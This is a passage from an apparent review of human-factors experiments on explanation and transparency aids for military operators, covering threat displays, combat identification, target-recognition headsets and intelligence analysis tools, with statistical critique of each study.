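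Despite these problems, the combat experiment tested whether pilots could use explanatory graphics during a fight, which the earlier experiment could not. The earlier task, picking the greatest of three threats, required a single judgement with a correct answer. In a fight, pilots have to keep revising their judgement while they fly, at a pace set by an opponent who reacts to their moves. A graphic that helps in a quiet laboratory could be useless if pilots had no time to look at it. Bunting and colleagues concluded that their results supported using explanatory graphics in realistic conditions, and the pilots' success in attacking with the fuller display is reasonable evidence that they could use it under pressure.

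### Explanation or extra information

It is much less clear that the pilots benefited from an explanation. A launch success zone explains why an aircraft is a threat, but it also shows a pilot when to fire and which way to flee, so it would be useful even to a pilot who never ranked threats. The difference between the two experimental displays was the pilot's own zone, which shows what the pilot's missile can do and does not explain the enemy's threat in any obvious way.

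The displays also had no recommendation to explain, because the researchers deliberately avoided giving advice. The experiments therefore compared people with and without additional evidence, not whether an explanation helped people decide when to follow a machine. Neither study's abstract reports rates of hits, misuse or disuse. By contrast, later Australian experiments used graphs of a recommender's calculations to explain a specific piece of advice that the participant could accept or reject.

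To separate these effects in the cockpit, researchers would need to add a recommendation, such as a marker on the aircraft that software ranked as the greatest threat, and test the zones with and without it. If the zones helped equally in both cases, their benefit would come from the tactical information. If they helped more with the marker, they would probably be helping pilots use the recommendation.

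The software would also need to be wrong some of the time, as the recommendations were in a recent experiment in an F-16 simulator. Suppose it marked aircraft A in the earlier example because it had misidentified A's missile as a longer-range one. A graphic drawn from the same data would show the pilot inside A's zone and make the wrong ranking look justified. If the software had identified the missile correctly but ranked A first only because it was closest, the graphic would show the pilot outside A's zone and inside B's, which would give the pilot a reason to reject the ranking. An experiment would have to include both kinds of error, because the graphic could encourage misuse in the first case and prevent it in the second.

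## Telling operators when and why a target-identification aid fails

The British cockpit displays showed pilots evidence about a threat but made no recommendation. In most experiments on target identification, a detector, a transponder reader or a software agent assesses each target, and the researchers make some of the assessments false. They can then tell participants how often the aid fails, why it fails or what evidence it used for a particular target, and see whether people accept more of the correct advice, more of the wrong advice, or both.

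### A reason for the detector's errors

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and indicated whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an imperfect automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust and made students rely on the aid more.

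A likely cause of the distrust is that a machine's errors can look inexplicable. If the aid misses a soldier whom the student can see plainly, the student may wonder what else it gets wrong. But if the student knows that the detector reacts to human-like shapes, and that a tree's shadow can look like one, a false alarm at a shadow is understandable and gives less reason to doubt the aid's answers on other slides.

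The explanation gave a general reason for the aid's errors, without a confidence value or any indication of which slides it had got wrong. A student could use the reason to check individual answers, for example by looking for shadows whenever the aid reported a soldier, and this would reduce misuse. But the results suggest that the reason also worked partly as an excuse for the aid, because it increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. If a student working alone is right on 80 of 100 slides and the aid is right on 60, a student who follows the aid on every slide gets 20 fewer right. Knowing why the aid fails can prevent that loss only if the student can also tell when it is failing.

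The same sentence in a training manual could therefore correct disuse in a unit whose aid is better than its operators and encourage misuse in a unit whose aid is worse.

### Why "unknown" is weaker evidence than "friend"

Some aids fail more predictably. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes two systems intended to reduce fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. Both let a gunner interrogate a possible target with a microwave or laser signal, much as a ship's IFF equipment does. Canadian researchers simulated an infantry version, with an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet.

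A target that does not answer is "unknown". Enemies do not answer, but neither do civilians or friendly soldiers whose transponders have failed. In an invented example, a patrol meets 80 friendly soldiers and 20 enemies. The transponders of 80 per cent of the friendly soldiers answer. One per cent of the enemies also produce a "friend" reply, perhaps with captured equipment.

| Reply | Friendly soldiers | Enemies | Total |
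|---|---|---|---|
| "Friend" | 64 | 0.2 | 64.2 |
| "Unknown" | 16 | 19.8 | 35.8 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person is friendly or hostile once the reply is known:

P(friend, given "friend") = (0.80 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20) = 0.997

P(enemy, given "unknown") = (0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.55

A "friend" reply makes it almost certain that the target is friendly, but after an "unknown" reply there is still a 45 per cent chance that it is. This difference depends partly on how many friends are nearby, but also on how well each reply separates friends from enemies. A friendly soldier is 80 times as likely as an enemy to produce a "friend" reply, whereas an enemy is only about five times as likely as a friendly soldier to produce an "unknown" one.

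The mix of people still matters a great deal for the weaker reply, "unknown". If half of the 100 people were enemies, the probability that an "unknown" target was hostile would rise to 83 per cent. If ten of the original 20 enemies were instead civilians without transponders, it would fall to 28 per cent.

A single reliability figure does not show how much the aid's two replies differ in reliability. If soldiers in the original example took every "unknown" to mean an enemy, the aid would be right for 84 people in 100. Someone given that figure might apply it to both replies, although one is right more than 99 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent.

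### Disclosing the aid's reliability

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people relied on a simulated combat-identification aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability. They measured reliance through response bias, meaning how readily a person judges a target hostile. Someone who believes that an "unknown" response from the aid usually means an enemy will need less visual evidence before firing.

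Signal detection theory gives the size of the adjustment that a perfectly calibrated person would make. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the best bias is

c = ln(P(friend) / P(enemy)) / d′

where the probabilities are those that apply after the reply. For a soldier with a d′ of 2, an "unknown" reply that means an enemy 55 per cent of the time calls for a bias of −0.11, close to neutral. One that means an enemy 83 per cent of the time calls for −0.80, a clear readiness to fire. If killing a friend is worse than sparing an enemy, both values should be higher, but the gap between them stays the same. Researchers can therefore vary the aid's reliability and see whether people's bias moves in the right direction.

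Chan (2017) reports in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* that Wang and colleagues found that telling operators the aid's general reliability led to more appropriate trust and better performance. Wang and colleagues did not give operators a reason or a confidence value for each target.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then added reliability information to the aid's display and varied how it was presented. Presentation matters because a reliability figure from a briefing goes out of date when conditions change, and a soldier with a raised rifle has little time to consult a separate screen. Chan cites their work to support using graphics and simplified text, so that extra information does not add unnecessary workload.

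People cannot always correct for a fault they know about. In two other Canadian experiments, participants played infantry soldiers and tried to shoot only enemies. They did better with an aid that interrogated the target or one that tracked the positions of friendly troops than with no aid. When the researchers delayed the position updates by ten seconds, the tracking aid became much less effective, and it made no difference whether participants knew about the delay. Knowing that a position is ten seconds old does not tell a soldier where the friendly soldier has moved since.

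### Reasons and predictions for identifying ships

In Chan's own experiment, the explanations differed from target to target. The participants were 27 staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group who had little or no experience of identifying ships. Most had tertiary education, and 21 could program. After about 45 minutes of training, they classified vessels near Australian waters as friendly, neutral or suspect, using a list of suspicious behaviours and a decision tree.

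A software agent used an uninhabited aircraft's camera, radar and electronic sensors to recommend an identity for each vessel. Each participant worked with three versions of its display, in varying order, based on the levels of the US Army's transparency model. The simplest version showed the recommendation and a coloured symbol for each of three kinds of evidence: the vessel's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic emissions. Green meant no threat, red a possible threat and yellow no information. Another version added a written reason for each assessment, and the fullest included predictions as well.

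Each participant judged 20 vessels with each display, after two practice vessels. The agent was right about 14 of the 20. In the other six cases, it lacked information that the participant had, such as a reading from the ship's own radar or details the vessel broadcast about itself.

The table combines results from all 27 participants, with counts calculated from Chan's percentages. For a correct rejection in this study, a participant had to reject the wrong identity and choose the right one.

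| | Symbols only | With reasons | With reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 317 of 378 | 354 of 378 | 369 of 378 |
| Wrong advice rejected and right identity chosen | 134 of 162 | 123 of 162 | 132 of 162 |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 23 of 162 | 35 of 162 | 25 of 162 |
| All correct identifications | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
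| Bias, c | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time to accept correct advice | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

With the fullest display, participants accepted almost all the correct advice. Their acceptance of correct advice rose significantly at each step, although the step from reasons to predictions was barely significant and Chan did not correct for multiple comparisons. Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. Overall, they became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but also more willing to accept whatever the agent recommended.

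Adding only the reasons produced 37 more hits and 12 more cases of misuse. That would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong identity were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. But the rise in misuse was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when the display also included predictions. With only six wrong recommendations per person for each display, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

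The agent's reasons probably did so little to expose its errors because those errors came from missing information. The agent accurately analysed the information it had, so its written explanation could be true and persuasive even when the decisive fact appeared elsewhere on the screen. Participants had to notice the conflict themselves. Chan suggests that they may also have felt they needed a stronger argument to overrule an agent that had given its reasons.

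Rejecting wrong advice took more than seven seconds longer with either of the fuller displays than with the symbols. Accepting correct advice took slightly longer with the fullest display than with the simplest, but the difference was not significant, so the times do not support Chan's claim that transparency sped up acceptance. Chan asked participants to be quick but set no time limit. Rejections took 33 seconds on average, so many might have come too late under a 25-second limit like the one in the 2024 Australian experiment.

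Workload, measured with the unweighted NASA-TLX, did not differ significantly between displays. Participants rated their own performance better with more transparency, in line with their overall accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose from 4.76 with symbols to 5.22 with the fullest display. Trust in its ability to make decisions rose from 4.22 to 4.53, which could be due to chance. Participants were right to trust the analysis more than the decisions, because the analysis was always accurate and the decisions were right only 70 per cent of the time.

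Chan contrasts these results with a 2014 experiment by Helldin in which defence personnel classified targets without an aid, with the aid's proposed classification, and with both the classification and the reasoning behind it. More transparency improved their performance but increased their workload and decision time. The version with reasoning displayed far more information than the others, and participants thought that more training would have made them faster. Chan's short texts and coloured symbols may have been easier to absorb, but the participants, tasks and displays all differed, so the comparison cannot show why only Helldin found a higher workload.

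Chan's experiment mainly measured the effect of adding written reasons and predictions to a display that already gave some explanation. Even the simplest version of the display showed which kinds of evidence looked threatening, so no participant saw a recommendation alone. Participants also never identified vessels without the agent, a baseline Chan recommends for future work.

### Highlighting a target in a soldier's headset

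The US Army plans to build aided target recognition (AiTR) into combat vehicles and augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view. AiTR usually marks a possible target with a coloured box. A conspicuous box can draw attention away from everything else in view, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Researchers have also observed this effect in radiologists using computer-aided detection. A soft glow around the target might be less distracting.

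Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, compared these two cues with no cue at all. They analysed data from 40 male active-duty soldiers, who wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded an entry point. In each trial a uniformed figure walked towards them, and they had to shoot an enemy or let a friend pass. The figure's camouflage blended a friendly and an enemy pattern, with the correct pattern making up 100 per cent of it in the clearest version, 65 per cent in the next and 51 per cent in the hardest.

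The cue marked the approaching figure but also mistakenly marked three or four of the civilians in view. Meanwhile, the soldiers had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window, which tested whether the cue narrowed their attention. Each soldier completed 24 trials with each kind of cue and 24 without one.

Soldiers misidentified 7 per cent of the figures with the clearest camouflage, 12 per cent of those with the 65 per cent blend and half of those with the hardest blend. They mistook 31 per cent of friendly figures for enemies and 15 per cent of enemies for friends. Neither cue made an appreciable difference to these errors or helped soldiers notice the approaching figure sooner.

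This is unsurprising, because the cue was the same for a friend, an enemy and a wrongly marked civilian. It could help only with finding the figure, which was already easy because the figure always started from one of four places. The cue included no confidence value or reason, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining a target's classification would have reduced the errors.

The box may even have delayed decisions slightly. Soldiers decided when the figure was 25 metres away on average, compared with 27.7 metres without a cue and 27.3 metres with the glow. Gardony and colleagues present the result mainly as a small advantage of the glow over the box, but the glow was no better than having no cue.

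Soldiers rated their frustration at 45 out of 100 with the glow and 36 without a cue, and those who were more frustrated with the glow also made more errors while using it. Several reported eye discomfort. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and this may have made it flicker as the figure moved. The texture may therefore have caused the discomfort, and a smoother glow might avoid it.

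Soldiers showed little sign of attentional tunnelling. They reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in the windows, and overall the cues did not change this rate. But the civilians moved continuously, appeared in one of only four windows and were present in about 80 per cent of trials, so soldiers knew where to look and had good reason to keep looking.

### Showing an uncertain threat estimate

A later experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), used a modified version of the same task and added an estimate of whether the figure was an enemy. The analysis included 29 active-duty soldiers. In one condition, soldiers saw only the box. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above it showed the estimate, from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly an enemy). An estimate of 75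 filled three-quarters of the bar or eight of the dots.

The display updated ten times a second. An uncertain estimate varied more between updates, so soldiers could see uncertainty as movement without interpreting an error bar. As the figure came closer, the estimate became more accurate and less variable. The researchers expected both displays to improve accuracy, and the dots to work best because many people understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage.

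Neither display improved overall accuracy. The researchers also looked separately at the soldiers' "enemy" and "friendly" responses to figures with the clearest camouflage. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often each response was wrong. Near figures started 50 metres away and far ones 75 metres away.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" responses that were wrong | "Friendly" responses that were wrong |
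|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were more often right when they called a figure an enemy than when they called it friendly. Gardony, Whitig and Okano attribute this to training that makes soldiers cautious about friendly fire. The difference disappeared for distant figures when soldiers saw a threat estimate, and the researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see.

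When soldiers had the estimate, about twice as many of their "enemy" responses to far figures were wrong as when they didn't, and their "friendly" responses were no more accurate. The soldiers may well have relied on the estimate more, though the experiment did not measure trust directly. If they did, their reliance was not well calibrated.

This pattern is tentative. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" responses for each display, but did not compare "enemy" responses with and without the estimate. The uncertainty ranges for the box and the dots overlap, and the printed range for the bar, 1 to 22 per cent, does not contain the bar's own figure of 39 per cent. The range is probably a misprint, because the paper also reports no difference between the error rates of the two responses with the bar, which fits 39 per cent.

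The explanation based on training is also doubtful. If training had made soldiers cautious about firing, they should have been most cautious when the camouflage was ambiguous. Yet they identified 55 per cent of the figures with the 65 per cent blend as enemies, compared with 34 per cent of those with the clearest camouflage. Half the figures in each group were enemies.

A simpler explanation for the errors is that soldiers decided too early. The researchers had added points and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first, to encourage quick decisions. Average response time was 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment. Soldiers who decided that quickly about a far figure probably used the estimate when it was least accurate, although they could have waited for it to settle.

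The quicker pace may also have made the whole task harder. Soldiers misidentified 27 per cent of the figures with the clearest camouflage, against 7 per cent in 2022, though the researchers had also changed other parts of the task. A programming error added a variable delay of about a second to responses for distant figures, so the researchers could not analyse whether the estimates made soldiers faster or slower.

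The bar and the dots showed confidence, but they also gave soldiers a classification, which the box alone did not. A soldier who sees an estimate stay near 90 learns both that the figure is probably an enemy and that the software is fairly sure. The experiment had no condition with a plain "friendly" or "enemy" label from the same software, so it could not show whether displaying the uncertainty helped or harmed. The displays also gave no reasons, so a soldier who saw eight filled dots could not tell whether the software had recognised the camouflage or reacted to something irrelevant.

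## Cues and explanations for imagery and intelligence analysts

Whereas a soldier with a headset judges one figure at a time, usually within seconds, an imagery analyst works through pictures of a wide area, taken from aircraft or satellites, to answer a question from intelligence staff. The question may be as narrow as how many armoured vehicles a scene contains, or as open as what is going on there. Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999), in *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document*, divide the work into three processes. During orientation, the analyst works out which objects would answer the question and gathers background reports and other material. During information extraction, the analyst finds and identifies those objects and interprets what they are doing. During reporting, the analyst turns the conclusions into text and annotated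 pictures.

Analysts who support current operations have little time. Working faster lets them get through more imagery, and some targets soon move. A mobile missile launcher, for example, can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, according to *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997).

An all-source analyst combines imagery with intercepted signals, reports from human sources and published material. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) note in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* that this information is often incomplete and contradictory. The analyst uses it to make judgements, such as how likely it is that a government ordered an attack. Under NATO guidance, analysts should rate that likelihood on a five-point scale and, separately, their confidence in the judgement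 as low, medium or high.

Imagery analysts and all-source analysts need different explanations. An imagery analyst can check a box around a vehicle by looking at the picture inside it. An all-source analyst checking a machine's answer has to open the reports it is based on and ask whether their writers were in a position to know, so an explanation is of little use to this analyst unless it leads back to those reports.

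### Working analysts at Langley

Malek and colleagues studied six working analysts from two units at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, with one to seven and a half years of experience. In a fictional scenario, the analysts used 22 radar images to judge whether a claim that no Soviet tanks had left their garrison was true. The researchers had made the images by placing real radar returns from vehicles into real backgrounds, and almost all the analysts took them for genuine. Every analyst moved back and forth between orientation, extraction and reporting several times. The usual laboratory task, finding an object in a single picture, therefore covers only a fraction of the job.

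The analysts then rated 110 features of their workstations. No feature marked targets automatically, but one resembled an explanation aid, a log of the estimated accuracy of the software's measurements. The analysts rated this log 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness, but the best existing version scored 3.25 for usability.

Four of the seven features that the analysts did not find useful involved an image's histogram, the distribution of its brightness values. Malek and colleagues suspect that a lack of time was partly responsible. Analysts in a hurry skip tools that take practice, so they never learn to use them. An explanation display that takes time to learn could easily go unused for the same reason.

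The Langley study did not compare conditions or measure accuracy. None of the controlled experiments described below appears to have used working analysts as operators.

### Cue boxes on radar images

The radar-image study by See and colleagues is a baseline for the effects of cues without explanations. There was no evidence that US forces had destroyed any Iraqi mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards, the US Air Force wanted software to help crews find such launchers, particularly in the F-15E. The aircraft's synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as the plane flies, and vehicles usually appear as clusters of bright spots. An improved version of the radar had a resolution of about 4 feet.

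The 12 participants were volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had used radar operationally, although nine had taken part in earlier experiments with radar images. They looked for a Scud launcher in 180 images with four cue boxes and in the same 180 without them. Half saw the images with boxes first. Every image contained the launcher, a lorry of similar shape and a communications van. Participants clicked on the object they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They worked at their own pace and could turn the boxes off.

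The boxes marked the four spots that a detection program had scored highest. In a third of the images, all four boxes missed the vehicles. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the lorry. In the rest, three boxes marked all three vehicles.

Overall, participants found the launcher in 79 per cent of the images, with or without the boxes. They took 5.5 seconds on average with the boxes and 5.4 without. Only their confidence changed, from 4.1 without boxes to 4.4 with them.

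Sensitivity did not change either. Because the launcher was always there, See and colleagues used a version of d′ for choosing among several objects, and treated the three vehicles as the choices. On this model, the participant picks whichever vehicle looks most like a launcher, and the share of correct choices is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)² dx

Here φ is the standard normal curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and the integral runs over all values of x. A d′ of 0 gives one correct choice in three, the same as guessing, and a d′ of 1 gives about 63 per cent correct. The average d′ was 1.8 in both conditions. This figure is not comparable with a d′ for accepting and rejecting advice.

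The gain in confidence was largest where participants made the most errors. At the most cluttered of the three sites, which had scattered bushes and pine trees, they were right 63 per cent of the time without boxes and 62 per cent with them, but their confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8. See and colleagues regard higher confidence as a benefit in itself, because operators need to trust their decisions under difficult conditions. But someone who is wrong on nearly four images in ten has good reason to be unsure, and may be less likely to ask for a second look if they feel more confident.

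The results differed according to what the boxes marked:

| | Launcher found | Time for correct answers | Confidence (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| Boxes on no vehicles | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and lorry | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that participants with only false cues did worse than they would have with no cues. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the "no boxes" figures are averages over all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different set of 60. A launcher that the program missed may also have been harder for a person to see. Measuring the harm from false cues would have required comparing results on the 60 images with only false cues to results on the same images without boxes. The overall result does not have this problem, since it compares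 the same 180 images.

Nothing about the boxes showed which ones to trust, although the program had computed a score for each and the researchers had used those scores to choose the four boxes. Displaying the scores would have been a simple way to test an explanation. It might not have helped much, because the scores measured how strongly a spot stood out from its surroundings, and a tree can stand out as much as a launcher. The part of the software meant to classify the spots was not ready because it lacked training images.

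### Supporting information and confidence values

An earlier experiment did vary the supporting information. As See and colleagues describe it, Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed participants distorted scenes with seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets. The aid put a black square on each object it classified as a target, and participants could ask for more information about that object. Depending on the version, they got the closest match from a set of known targets, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. The aid always marked 90 per cent of the targets, but it also marked either 10 or 40 per cent of the non-targets.

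Participants did better with any version of the aid than without one. Of these versions, the one with three ranked matches produced the best results when the aid made few false alarms and the worst when it made many. See and colleagues offer no reason for the reversal. A list of three target types may help a person decide which target an object is, but may also lead them to assume that it must be one of the three. That assumption is often wrong when 40 per cent of the harmless objects carry a square.

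Most participants said that under high time pressure they would prefer the single match with a confidence rating. In a follow-up with that version, Entin and Entin (1997) found that people were more accurate with the aid but took about 25 per cent longer to decide. Having to call up the supporting information may have caused part of the delay.

A recommendation without an explanation does not save much time either. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991), whose work See and colleagues also review, gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to identify a ship in an infrared image. An aid that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time improved their accuracy, but one that was right half the time did not improve it significantly. Even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds. The time limit made no difference to accuracy, so it may not have put people under much pressure. With savings this small, an explanation that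 took even one second to read would be worthwhile only if it prevented errors.

Crew members in an Air Force trial also asked for confidence values. In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (1998), Riegler, Stewart and colleagues evaluated target-recognition software from Sandia National Laboratories aboard the E-8C JSTARS, an aircraft that watches the ground by radar and passes targets to fighters. The software drew a box around each possible launcher, coloured to show how many of the three recognition stages it had passed. Objects that passed all three also got a label, such as "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised.

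All four crew members who filled in questionnaires found the boxes and labels useful and gave the importance of confidence levels the top score of 5. Three asked for a confidence rating to be added. One suggested a simple figure such as 60, 70 or 80 per cent and expected it to be necessary for targeting decisions.

The software already calculated a probability for each object but showed it in a separate window. Of the three crew members who rated that window's effect on workload, two said it increased their workload somewhat and one saw no change. So they seem to have wanted the number beside the label, where they could read it without looking away from the image.

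Accurate confidence figures could help an operator who is short of time choose which labels to check. Suppose an aid labels 100 objects as launchers, 50 with a confidence of 90 per cent and 50 with 60 per cent, and that these figures are accurate. Five labels in the first group and 20 in the second would then be wrong. An operator who has time to check only 50 labels, and who recognises every wrong label on checking it, would find about 12 errors by choosing at random but 20 by checking the low-confidence group. If the figures did not match the aid's real error rates, this advantage could disappear or reverse.

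Riegler and colleagues did not test whether the numbers the crew members wanted would help. Their evaluation had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, and at least one of the four crew members had seen parts of the system only in a laboratory demonstration. The crew members' wishes are good evidence of what they found lacking, but the pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice about icing also had the number they wanted.

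### An interactive system for finding camouflage

Recent software can give much more explanation than a confidence value. Hogue's *From Transparency to Agency*, a doctoral study at the University of Oklahoma, tested whether this helps people understand the software and trust it more. The 150 participants searched for camouflaged objects, some using an interactive explainable system called MURDOC and others a baseline system called FACE. They then answered questions about their understanding of the system, their trust in it and its usability.

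Participants found MURDOC more interactive and engaging than the baseline, but they did not understand it significantly better and trusted it only modestly more. They generally understood what the systems could do but were only moderately willing to rely on them, a difference Hogue calls the understanding–trust gap.

The baseline may be one reason for the small effect. FACE stands for Find and Acquire Camouflage Explainability, according to AFSC Software, a US Air Force software organisation whose engineers worked on the system with Hogue. AFSC Software also says the system uses "self-explainable" artificial intelligence. If the baseline group saw the system's own explanations, the experiment compared interactive explanations with simpler ones, and a comparison with no explanation might have shown a larger gain.

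The gap is not necessarily a fault, because moderate reliance is appropriate for a detector that often misses well-hidden objects. The abstract does not report detection accuracy or decisions on individual images, so readers cannot tell from it whether participants trusted the system too little.

As a remedy, Hogue proposes giving users more control. A prototype lets them select a region for the software to examine and adjust how sensitive the software is, but Hogue has not yet tested these controls with users. Raising a detector's sensitivity usually finds more targets but also produces more false alarms, which may cancel the benefit. See and colleagues review an older study in which people were no better at finding targets with a radar aid that added three false alarms to each image than they were without it.

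Many image-recognition systems produce a heat map to explain a result, colouring the parts of the picture that most influenced it. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* found that people who had already seen an object detector's output understood the detector no better with such maps. They already looked at the features that mattered to the detector, so they could work out much of its reasoning from the output alone. But neither the output nor the maps made them better at telling the detector's hits from its misses. That ability matters more to an analyst, and a map could support it only if it accurately showed what the detector had used.

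### Explaining damage in satellite images

In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied a civilian task that resembles part of military imagery analysis. Participants compared satellite images from before and after a natural disaster and rated the damage to a building as none, minor, major or complete destruction. An analyst at Langley had made a similar comparison between radar pictures of the same area taken nine days apart.

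The researchers first asked 60 people recruited online to rate damage and to write explanations that would convince others. They found four common approaches:

- A causal explanation linked the damage to its likely cause, such as a flood whose traces were visible around the building.
- A comparison pointed out differences between the two pictures.
- Some people described how much of the building was damaged.
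- Others argued from the number of damaged buildings or the state of the surrounding area.

Another 60 people then rated damage using these explanations, believing they came from an AI system. Using human explanations let the researchers test forms that no software could yet produce. Each participant rated four pairs of images, five times per pair. They first rated the images alone, then rated them again after each new aid was added, starting with the supposed AI's damage rating, followed by marks showing where it detected damage, short texts about those marks, and an overall explanation. With each rating, they also placed a pin on the damaged spot. In one of the four cases the AI's rating was wrong, and in another its rating was right but the marks were in the wrong place.

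When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of participants who saw a causal explanation recovered between seeing the bare rating and seeing the full explanation. This change was significantly more favourable than with any of the other three kinds of explanation, and it came mainly when the short texts appeared. One participant disagreed with the reasoning and wrote that "it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct". The poor reasoning had helped this participant see that the rating was wrong, which is what an explanation needs to do to prevent misuse.

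When only the location was wrong, the causal explanation did more harm than two of the other kinds. Participants moved their pins away from the true damage to follow the marks. They did so as soon as the marks appeared, before reading any text, so the marks, not the causal argument, must have misled them. Morrison, Shin and colleagues suggest that people who argue from causes also mark pictures more persuasively.

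When the rating was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Participants also found explanations most helpful when the rating and the location were both correct, even though explanations were least needed in those cases.

These findings rest on very few examples. Only 15 people saw each kind of explanation in each case, and all 15 saw the same explanation of the same pair of images. The causal explanation of a wrong rating was a single text about a wildfire, while the explanations it outperformed concerned a hurricane and floods. The wildfire text may have been a poor argument, or its picture may have been easier to judge on a second look. To reduce this problem, Morrison, Shin and colleagues compared changes in each person's answers instead of final accuracy, but they acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of the explanation from that of the image.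 They also had no group that looked at the pictures five times without explanations, so part of any improvement could have come from looking longer. Analysts with a queue of images would rarely have time to look at each one five times.

### AI tools for all-source analysis

The 2025 experiment by Nitzl and colleagues came closer to all-source work, although all its material was published news. The participants were soldiers on a master's course in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They received 50 news articles and had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017, for which governments gave conflicting explanations. About a third of the articles were useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were unrelated.

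The researchers randomly assigned the soldiers to two groups, and the analysis included 14 with AI tools and 15 without. The AI tools were a search that answered whole questions and cited its sources, automatic summaries, and automatic labels for people, places, organisations and times. The group without AI had an ordinary keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven experienced analysts had answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the standard.

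The group with AI scored significantly higher. Its advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured, and it had no significant advantage on questions that required an argument. Its estimates of the likelihood of various claims were also closer to those of the experienced analysts. The time limit put pressure on both groups, which answered fewer of the later questions well because they were running out of time.

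The group that gave better answers was no more confident in its judgements than the other group. Both groups were less confident than the experienced analysts, who averaged 2.38 on the three-point scale, compared with 2.02 for the soldiers. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that soldiers in both groups knew they had not had time to read everything. In the radar-image study, by contrast, cues raised confidence but not accuracy.

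Nitzl and colleagues also infer that AI can save time, because the experienced analysts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the soldiers with AI took 30 minutes. But the software stopped both the soldiers with AI and the group without it at 30 minutes. The experiment can show that people produced better answers with AI within a fixed time, but not how long either group would have needed to reach the experts' standard.

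The experiment varied access to AI tools, not explanations. The search tool provided source references, which are a kind of explanation, but no group received its answers without them. The gain may have come entirely from faster searching and shorter reading.

The references mattered most when the search was wrong. The correct answer to two questions was "none" or "nothing". One of these asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the gas attack. The search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. A soldier who opened the cited article could have noticed that it did not support the answer, but checking would have taken some of the 25 minutes allowed for all 21 questions. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers checked.

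## US Army experiments on showing a machine's plan, reasons and predictions

When a machine proposes an action, such as sending a drone to a particular place, the operator has to judge the plan, the reasons for it and what will probably happen. No document can confirm that the proposal is right, whereas soldiers in the German experiment could check the search tool's answer by opening the article it cited. In 2014 the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what a machine should show to help operators judge its proposals, and later experiments on explanation aids have often used this model to define their conditions.

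### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out the SAT model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They adapted it from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, comprehend what they mean and project what will happen next. An "agent" here is software or a robot that can plan its own actions.

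In a hypothetical example, an operator with several drones needs to identify a lorry at night, and the agent proposes a drone that is not the nearest.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
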